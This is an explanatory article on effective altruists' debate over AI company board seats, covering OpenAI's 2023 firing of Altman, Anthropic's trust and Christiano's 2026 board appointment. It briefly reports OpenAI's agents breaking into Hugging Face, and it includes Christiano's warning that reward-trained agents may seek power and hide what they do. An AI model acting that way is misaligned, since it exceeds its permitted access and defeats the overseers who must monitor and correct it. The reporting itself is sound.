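# Effective altruists' debate over holding seats on AI company boards

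## How effective altruists came to sit on OpenAI's board, and what happened in November 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began largely with charity evaluation and global poverty, but during the 2010s many of its members came to see the risk from advanced artificial intelligence as one of the world's most important problems. A few of them took seats on the boards of companies building such systems. In November 2023, two directors with ties to the movement joined two others in firing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Within five days Altman had his job back and the two directors with EA ties had lost their seats. Effective altruists have argued about it ever since, mostly on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site. Some think such seats are worth holding, some think seeking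 them does more harm than good, and some blame the way these directors acted.

The movement was already in trouble. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the prominent EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed in November 2022, and a jury had convicted him of fraud about two weeks before OpenAI's board acted. The journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* that EA-aligned employees at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out in April 2018 over dishonesty and reckless risk-taking, failed, and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he remained a trustee of its US branch until 2019.

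### The 2017 grant and the seat

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest funder associated with EA, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid in equal parts over three years. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work with one other director.

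Open Philanthropy cared more about the board seat than about what its money would buy. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, and that the case for the grant depended on a chance to shape OpenAI's approach to safety. It reasoned that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk, so it was worth building a relationship with OpenAI early. Karnofsky planned to visit roughly once a week and to press for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment). OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funds for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal.

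Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

The three-year term ended in 2020. Open Philanthropy had planned a fuller review at that point to decide whether to renew the arrangement. According to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist on AI who contacted the funder to check, it let the arrangement lapse instead, and hardly anyone noticed. Karnofsky stayed on the board, but no agreement now entitled Open Philanthropy to a seat.

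Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. He and Daniela Amodei, whose engagement had been disclosed four years earlier, were by then married, and she was helping her brother start Anthropic, a rival AI company. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructed the succession from tax filings and archived web pages. Helen Toner joined on 8 September 2021, and in October or November OpenAI replaced Karnofsky's name with hers on its website. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber's inference that Karnofsky picked her for his seat is plausible, but a commenter on the timeline pointed out that the deal had expired, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but could not have forced her onto the board. The expired deal also gave her no protection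 if her colleagues wanted to remove her.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board separately in November 2018. Loeber could find no public account of how she came to join. She had served on the board of Effective Ventures UK, an EA charity, and she sat with Toner on the small advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy mostly funded.

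### What the board had the power to do

OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's directors kept control of it. Because a nonprofit has no owners, investors in the for-profit arm, chiefly Microsoft, could not vote the directors out. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level in all areas) benefits all of humanity. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had himself said that the board should be able to fire him.

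David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is ordinarily among a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may properly fire a chief executive it finds is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI's own review had already concluded that the board had the power to fire its chief executive.

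Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023: the investor Reid Hoffman, the Musk associate Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. The board had been quarrelling for more than a year, according to the New York Times reporting that Willison summarised in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Six directors remained: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and company president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Toner; and McCauley. Four votes were therefore enough to dismiss Altman. Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely had even one of the three who left stayed on.

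### Five days in November

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a paper that criticised some of OpenAI's safety practices and praised Anthropic's. Altman tried to have her removed from the board over it, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. In sworn testimony from October 2025, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said he had at one point supported asking her to leave.

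Sutskever was also discussing his own complaints about Altman with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it only to those three directors, by disappearing email, because he believed that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever testified that he thought firing Altman was appropriate.

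On Friday 17 November the four voted to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chairman and as a director, and he then quit the company. They said in a public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. They gave no examples. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and when she tried to bring Altman back, it replaced her with Emmett Shear, formerly of Twitch. In a memo to staff that Sunday the four stood by the decision and again cited Altman's lack of transparency, without giving details.

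The staff were not persuaded, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Other reports put the workforce nearer 800, but on any count more than nine in ten signed. Microsoft had made the threat credible by announcing that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had also offered jobs to departing employees, to prevent OpenAI's collapse and protect Microsoft's investment, as California Insider reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion, as Lovely notes.

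Sutskever himself signed the letter, and said at the 2026 trial that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he described executives telling the directors that week that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying to the effect that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

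On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers.

### The review, and the reasons the directors gave

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman", and also that "his conduct did not mandate removal". People on both sides have quoted one finding without the other. The two are compatible, since the directors could be allowed to fire him without being obliged to. The summary contains no finding on whether firing him was wise.

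The summary is more definite about the directors' motives and methods. It describes the November statement as an accurate account of their decision and rationale, and attributes the decision to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also says the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and did not expect to destabilise the company. OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop noted in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), so outsiders have only a summary from a committee of the board that had taken Altman back.

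The board members Altman had defeated, though, gave much the same account of the motive. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow OpenAI's work. A week later she told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. She gave no details until May 2024, in an interview that the newsletter Transformer summarised. She said that Altman had not told the board before launching ChatGPT, and that he had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

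Toner and McCauley repeated the core of this under oath, in video depositions that the jury saw in May 2026. Toner said there was "no one single cause". The directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and Sutskever's approach to her had been a starting point, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and said she was used to the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley described complaints from senior leaders, "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling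 us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice.

Altman denied this, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed part of the affair to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's suit that month, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But the case was about OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, and the jurors did not have to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

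The record is therefore much clearer about what the directors believed than about whether each charge was true. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the people concerned. One was that Altman had misrepresented whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed an internal safety review. Sutskever said in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through it. This charge is also a reason to be careful with the claim that the firing was "not about safety". Although neither woman says she voted to stop a dangerous product, McCauley testified that the board's oversight was in doubt just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, and a director who serves in order to oversee safety has particular reason to object to being misinformed about it.

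### Who counted as an effective altruist

Much of the press nonetheless treated the affair as the work of effective altruists, and how fair that was depends on who counts as one. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had said that none of its directors was an effective altruist. Afterwards the news site Semafor counted three directors with deep ties to the movement, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and described Sutskever as broadly sympathetic. Lovely disagrees with both. He found Toner's and McCauley's connections extensive, which makes OpenAI's denial hard to defend. The case for counting D'Angelo was that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and voiced similar worries about AI. But none of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. Lovely also argues that worrying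 about superintelligent machines isn't enough to count Sutskever, since Alan Turing had the same worry.

Gwern Branwen doubts that "EA" is a good description of the four who voted, though he adopts it for the sake of argument when he contends that they were in a weak position throughout. Ben Pace, writing on LessWrong, took the opposite view. When another user argued that Karnofsky did not owe his seat mainly to the movement, Pace reviewed Karnofsky's public statements and found that he had written in 2013 that he and his colleagues were proud to be part of effective altruism. The statement appeared on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Pace concluded that an EA organisation had obtained a seat on OpenAI's board, and that what its holders did with it reflects on EA whether or not they accept the label. He acknowledged, as evidence against his view,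 that most of the press coverage of GiveWell he looked through never mentioned the movement.

The 2017 grant page confirms Pace's account of where the seat came from, but that doesn't mean the movement fired Altman. The two EA-linked directors had only two of the six votes. To remove Altman, they needed Sutskever, who wrote the case against him, and D'Angelo, who probably asked Sutskever to put it in writing. People still associate the firing with the movement, though. At Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI asked him about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's to Anthropic through his marriage. Sutskever, who had voted with Toner, said he had only "vague knowledge" of her connection to Open Philanthropy.

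## The view that board seats are worth holding

People who favour taking board seats argue that a director can influence a company more than an outsider can. Researchers who think an AI company is careless can publish or lobby, but the company can ignore them. A director can raise the problem while plans are still easy to change, ask for information that outsiders never see, and vote on who runs the company. If OpenAI mattered as much as Open Philanthropy expected in 2017, even a small improvement in its behaviour could be worth far more than the $30 million grant.

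Karnofsky defended the grant on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, some months before the board fired Altman. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of its purpose was to gain a role in early decisions. In the transcript that circulated on the EA Forum, the sentence where he ranks the grant against Open Philanthropy's others is garbled. One reader took him to be very uncertain about the grant, though the rest of what he says is plainly a cautious defence of it.

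The most informed public account of what Karnofsky did with his OpenAI board seat comes from an EA Forum commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and discussed the matter with him. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter wasn't sure what the law allowed anyone to share, and added that it is hard to show that any one director changed an outcome, which is true of boards in general. But the commenter named no decision that OpenAI made differently because of Karnofsky, and the same description could fit a director with no influence.

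Another forum user called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, partly because he thought the seat had led OpenAI to put more emphasis on alignment. When OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years, someone in the same discussion said the grant had been worth making. But the pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the total grew about 4.2-fold a year, as a reply assumed, that would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. Karnofsky had also left the board well before the pledge, and Sutskever, who was in charge of the alignment programme, would have been at OpenAI with or without the grant.

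The defence is stronger on whether OpenAI needed the money. The commenter who had spoken with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to get going without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have sought investors and set up its for-profit arm a little before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more. A sceptic replied that this kind of research is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a model that impresses investors. On those numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one success. The sceptic granted that the money matters much less to a laboratory with plenty of other funds. If a laboratory could already afford 300 draws, 30 more would raise its chance of success by little more than a percentage point, and OpenAI's founding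 donors had pledged up to $1 billion. This weakens any criticism of the grant that depends on the money having made OpenAI possible, such as that of the LessWrong user Stephen Fowler.

The seat may still have done harm in other ways. The user who called the grant Open Philanthropy's best also guessed that people with EA motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He thought that the grant had led few of them to work there, and that their presence was probably good on balance.

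### Whether the seat carried real power

Gwern Branwen thinks the EA-linked directors only ever had the power that Altman gave them. Many forum users wrote as though the board had mistakenly hired Altman and, if competent, could easily have got rid of him. Gwern pointed out that Altman co-founded OpenAI, was at one time one of its two directors, and voted for all the directors who came later. He also oversaw the design of the for-profit arm, including the board's control over it, and the contracts with Microsoft. Altman had therefore chosen the board himself and given it the power to fire him.

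Gwern thinks this history also explains why the directors trusted Altman for so long. Someone who wanted to keep control probably wouldn't have started by giving it away. Altman had turned down equity in the company and accepted terms for investors that made it harder to raise money. He didn't need to do this, since he could have used a simpler structure like that of Mozilla, an ordinary company owned by a nonprofit. Gwern concludes that Altman was sincere in 2018 and 2019, when OpenAI was short of cash and nobody expected it to be worth $90 billion a few years later. In Gwern's account, Altman changed his mind after OpenAI succeeded and quietly tried to take the power back. By the time the directors noticed, the organisation was in most respects his, and Gwern thinks there was "Not much, really" that they could have done about it.

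The account of who built OpenAI is solid. Altman's change of heart is Gwern's inference, and Altman may not have known how much he was giving away. One commenter noted that Sutskever was loyal to Altman when he joined the board, and that several other directors probably became more worried about AI only later. The 2017 seat was also not purely a gift. According to the commenter who had spoken with Karnofsky, Altman was relaxed and would have been content with a refusal, but the larger grant was Open Philanthropy's idea.

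Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, accepted much of this but not the conclusion. He suggested that Altman's original generosity may have come from distrust of his future self, which he wanted a board to restrain, or from seeking status, which at the time went to people who looked careful about AI and gave effective altruists a say. Dai thought the directors should have considered early on which it was. If Altman distrusted himself, they could have discussed it openly with him, asked for more power or for failsafes, hired advisers who understood corporate politics, and got him to tell the public why the board was there. If he was seeking status, they could have worked to keep caution about AI respected by giving speeches and writing articles about the risk and OpenAI's commitments. Dai also suggested that effective altruists could have publicly made their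 support conditional on their freedom, including that of directors, to criticise OpenAI, and could have secured the same freedom for its past and present staff.

That last idea would have helped most in 2023, when Toner nearly lost her seat over a paper criticising OpenAI. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy could have insisted on it. If OpenAI did not need the $30 million, which is the best defence of the grant, then threatening to withhold the money would have had little effect. Still, a founder who was giving away power might have given away more if someone had simply asked.

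The week of the firing showed that the board's legal power could far exceed its practical power. The directors could lawfully dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave together for Microsoft, which would have left the nonprofit in control of very little. On 18 November, the day after the firing, a forum user who still thought the seat a good bet worried that Altman might start a less careful laboratory, or return and remove the safety-minded directors. Altman returned that same week. The vote still had some effect. A commenter on the EA Forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* thought Altman had emerged with a very strong grip on OpenAI and a badly damaged reputation.

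### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose founders had mostly come from OpenAI, tried a different design. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's main innovation was to add a trust to that form. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success. They hold a special Class T stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and the number of seats they control this way grew in stages to four of the seven. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

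All of the first five trustees had some tie to effective altruism. Zach Robinson was running the American arm of Effective Ventures, and Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell. Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long recommended. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and Jason Matheny had used Open Philanthropy's money to found the Georgetown centre where Toner worked. Only Shah, now the chair, remains. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat has been empty since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Going straight from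 overseeing a company to working for it is legal and not unusual, but it does little to support the Trust's claim to independence.

The trustees have not filled the board with effective altruists either. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from early October (loops, 2026), listed three directors elected by the Trust: Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. With that seat empty, the Trust's directors could vote together against the other three and still lose, because Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties.

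Critics on the forums have mostly worried about documents that nobody outside Anthropic has seen. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the AI Lab Watch project, argued that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had acknowledged a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement. When loops looked for it in the company's certificate of incorporation, he found only a way to convert the Class T stock that needs the Trust's own consent. He inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, was not public either. A remark in the LessWrong copy of the post added that, after OpenAI,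 it would be dangerous to assume that power inside an AI company matches what is on paper.

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust will continue to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will get a single new share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so any influence they have comes through advice and their choice of directors.

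In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right about the votes, the forum critics were right that somebody could overrule the trustees, though they had been looking mainly at investors. A co-founder and the staff defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's founders and staff would have a lawful way to do much the same thing. That could spare the company a crisis like OpenAI's, but it also means that the Trust is weakest in a dispute where the founders and employees agree with each other.

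### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Christiano advised Open Philanthropy, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and served on Anthropic's Trust, which he left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its Safety and Security Committee and to its board, the successor to the board that fired Altman. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company that the foundation controls. He is keeping his government post but will take no part there in model evaluations or in anything to do with OpenAI, so his taking the seat means the government loses one of its most experienced people for that work.

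Christiano's reasons are close to Open Philanthropy's in 2017, but he thinks much less time remains. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade, and he believed the result would be superintelligence. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger is more than theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model. Constantin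 (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that by November Christiano thought the one-year figure was nearer 10%.

Christiano joined because he believed OpenAI could substantially reduce the risk if it chose to, by slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about the risks, and working towards common standards. He did not think OpenAI or the industry was on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

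The committee gives Christiano more specific powers than Karnofsky had. It has the final say on releases of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). Under agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, it can also demand safeguards or halt a release that would otherwise go ahead. Stopping one model is less drastic than firing a chief executive and less likely to send the whole staff to a competitor, though it would still cost employees and investors money. When OpenAI made those agreements, the committee had four members, including D'Angelo, who had stayed on from the 2023 board. A writer on the EA Forum said at the time that the committee had "real teeth" but doubted that part-time directors under heavy commercial pressure would use them. Christiano's arrival makes that doubt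 less serious, though he has only one vote.

Some LessWrong users were unhappy about Christiano's appointment because of concerns about integrity, not about how much power he would have. One commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* was "sad and disappointed", and wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with low integrity. The commenter considered Christiano the biggest influence on the strategy of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and thought it most reasonable to cut ties with the centre. Another user doubted that Christiano was still so influential, having seen little of him in these circles since he joined the government.

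The committee soon received a difficult case. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before wrote to it and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they believed their dealings with outsiders had never gone beyond their jobs. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable by human monitors, and said he had discussed this work with OpenAI board members and senior executives. Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox, and had reported it within minutes. She said she had already asked the company to remove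 that access. This is the researchers' account, and much of it could be confirmed or refuted only with OpenAI's own records.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. The committee oversees safety practices such as the auditing and monitoring. Its power over releases helps less when the company fires someone, yet directors depend on staff to tell them what is happening, as the 2023 board depended on Sutskever and Murati. If safety researchers at OpenAI are now afraid to speak, as the three fear, Christiano and his colleagues will have less information when they decide whether to stop a model. Christiano has asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Altman promised on 12 September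 to give independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and METR will be able to tell whether it receives that access.

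## The view that seeking seats does more harm than good

People who oppose taking board seats mostly accept that a director gains information and a vote. But they think the harm outweighs these benefits, however well the director does the job, because allies become less critical of the company, the public trusts it more than it should, and outsiders start to question the movement's motives.

### Silence and credibility

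On LessWrong in 2024, Stephen Fowler attacked the people behind Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. He argued that OpenAI was plainly not giving safety enough priority, and that this was the default outcome because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. He added that decision-makers who face no consequences for terrible decisions have no personal stake in them. He wanted objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision involving the people behind the grant, and he named Karnofsky and Christiano.

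When others asked why the grant was bad, Fowler said that it had done little for governance, since the board had failed to remove Altman. He also thought that the relationship had led people to take jobs at OpenAI, and that the grant had let the company "safety-wash" its product, though he was unsure how much that mattered. He roughly estimated that the same money could have run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group, for four to ten years.

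Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for a partnership, not for faster research. He pointed out that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets implied a real chance that he would stay out. If Altman had stayed out, Fowler would hardly have called the effect on governance underwhelming. Fowler moved slightly towards this view, but thought Open Philanthropy had known far more about OpenAI than the average bettor. The markets show that the seat was worth something in 2023, but not what a careful funder should have foreseen in 2017. Another commenter thought that buying the seat had been reasonable and that losing it, apparently without much resistance, was the mistake.

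Commenters also disagreed about blame. One said that people hide their mistakes when they expect punishment, which is why hospitals and the aviation industry try to investigate accidents without blaming anyone. Another replied that this works when the investigator is in charge of the people who made the mistake, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to, a question nobody answered well.

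The evidence that holding a seat keeps people from criticising the company is mixed. In 2022, after Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board, someone asked him whether the company made people sign agreements not to criticise it. He said that he didn't know and had not signed one. OpenAI did have such agreements with departing staff, and a critic complained that Karnofsky could have asked his contacts there or the director with EA ties. That looks more like a lack of curiosity than a deal to stay silent. Toner criticised OpenAI in print while she was a director, and nearly lost her seat over it. She and McCauley went much further after leaving the board. In 2024 they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", that OpenAI had been the company most likely to manage it, and that governments should regulate.

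Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to EA-linked groups, had come to a similar conclusion earlier. He had been an early backer of the AI company DeepMind and sat on its board. By April 2023 he thought he had failed to steer the industry this way, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. After Altman's firing, he told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them. Semafor presented this as a backer's doubts about running companies on EA principles. A reader on the EA Forum objected that Tallinn had only said such schemes were not enough, which few people had ever denied. The reader's interpretation is closer to Tallinn's words, and it is compatible with holding a board seat without depending on it.

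Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who writes on the EA Forum, wants effective altruists to confront the industry from outside. He thinks they have been too keen to work for AI companies, too willing to fund their safety teams, and too afraid of upsetting their leaders. He says ordinary people on social media can't understand why anyone who expects AI to threaten human extinction would help the companies building it and serve as their "PR props". He took the OpenAI affair as a sign that the years of being "in the room" might be over, and called for a more political strategy that includes making AI development morally shameful.

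Miller is right that the two messages conflict, but it is harder to show that the confusion did much damage. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that a Politico poll found 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The figure might have been higher if effective altruists had kept their distance from the companies, but their closeness hasn't reassured most people. Confrontation also has a drawback, since much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from people who worked in them or sat on their boards.

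### The charge of power-seeking

Richard Ngo's criticism, also from 2024, would apply even if the companies behaved well. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called a group "structurally power-seeking" if it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power", whatever its motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control how AI systems get their values, favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, keeping research secret, and recruiting students. Taking a seat on an AI company's board clearly fits this definition.

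Ngo accepted that nobody achieves anything without seeking some power. But he thought that AI safety groups sought it more than most other advocates did, partly because of how they reason. People who judge actions by their consequences quickly notice that power helps them get the results they want. Many also feel that time is short and that the rest of the world will not act until it is too late, so somebody needs a central plan. The movement also concentrates on a fairly uniform elite, which Ngo attributed to its youth, the abstractness of the risk, and the kind of people who founded it.

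Ngo thought that gathering power provokes resistance from the rest of the world. Because anyone can claim good intentions, and arguments for taking power are often rationalisations, outsiders discount the reasons and look at who would end up with more power. Ngo saw this resistance in criticism of companies that kept their models private, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the growth of a movement for open-source AI. He thought people could overrate any single piece of bad publicity, but that the damage adds up and encourages a feeling of "us vs them". He also expected power struggles over AI to get harder as more people realised that control over it was worth having, because those who are extremely good at winning such struggles would join in.

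Ngo suggested working on legitimacy, by informing the public and creating mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also suggested putting more weight on competence. Decision-makers will take AI more seriously as it improves, so whether they already worry about it matters less, and whether they can respond sensibly to confusing and stressful situations matters more. In a later addition, he warned that people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and will want still more control when they meet resistance.

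Anthropic's trustees have acted as if they agreed about competence, choosing directors from big business rather than AI safety. Ngo's theory fits the week of Altman's firing less well. OpenAI's employees had their own reasons to revolt, and would probably have done so against a board with no EA ties. The ties did let the press portray two of the six directors as a movement seizing the company.

Several readers were annoyed that Ngo had not mentioned in the first version of his LessWrong post that he worked at OpenAI. One wrote that OpenAI was trying to gain far more power than any company before it, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was other people trying to stop that. Another compared him to a tobacco company employee advising health campaigners, whose advice might be good but should come with a disclosure. Ngo added a disclosure. He agreed that AI companies seek power and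 that this is a big reason people distrust them, but he thought everyone already took it into account. The readers fairly objected to an OpenAI employee lecturing others about power-seeking, but their objection does little to support seeking board seats, because a director of an AI company shares in the power that makes people suspicious of the company.

Others questioned the comparison. One asked whether AI safety groups were more power-seeking than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo, who had no measurements, replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups and was not certain. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to treating everyone worried about AI as one bloc. He said he had spent his career avoiding plans in which "me and my friends get powerful", and that Open Philanthropy was not allowed to fund his organisation. Ngo answered that an atheist among Episcopalians and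 Baptists would give little weight to their theological differences if the two groups shared friends, motives and policies. In the argument over how many effective altruists sat on OpenAI's board, the movement's members had also defined an effective altruist more narrowly than journalists did.

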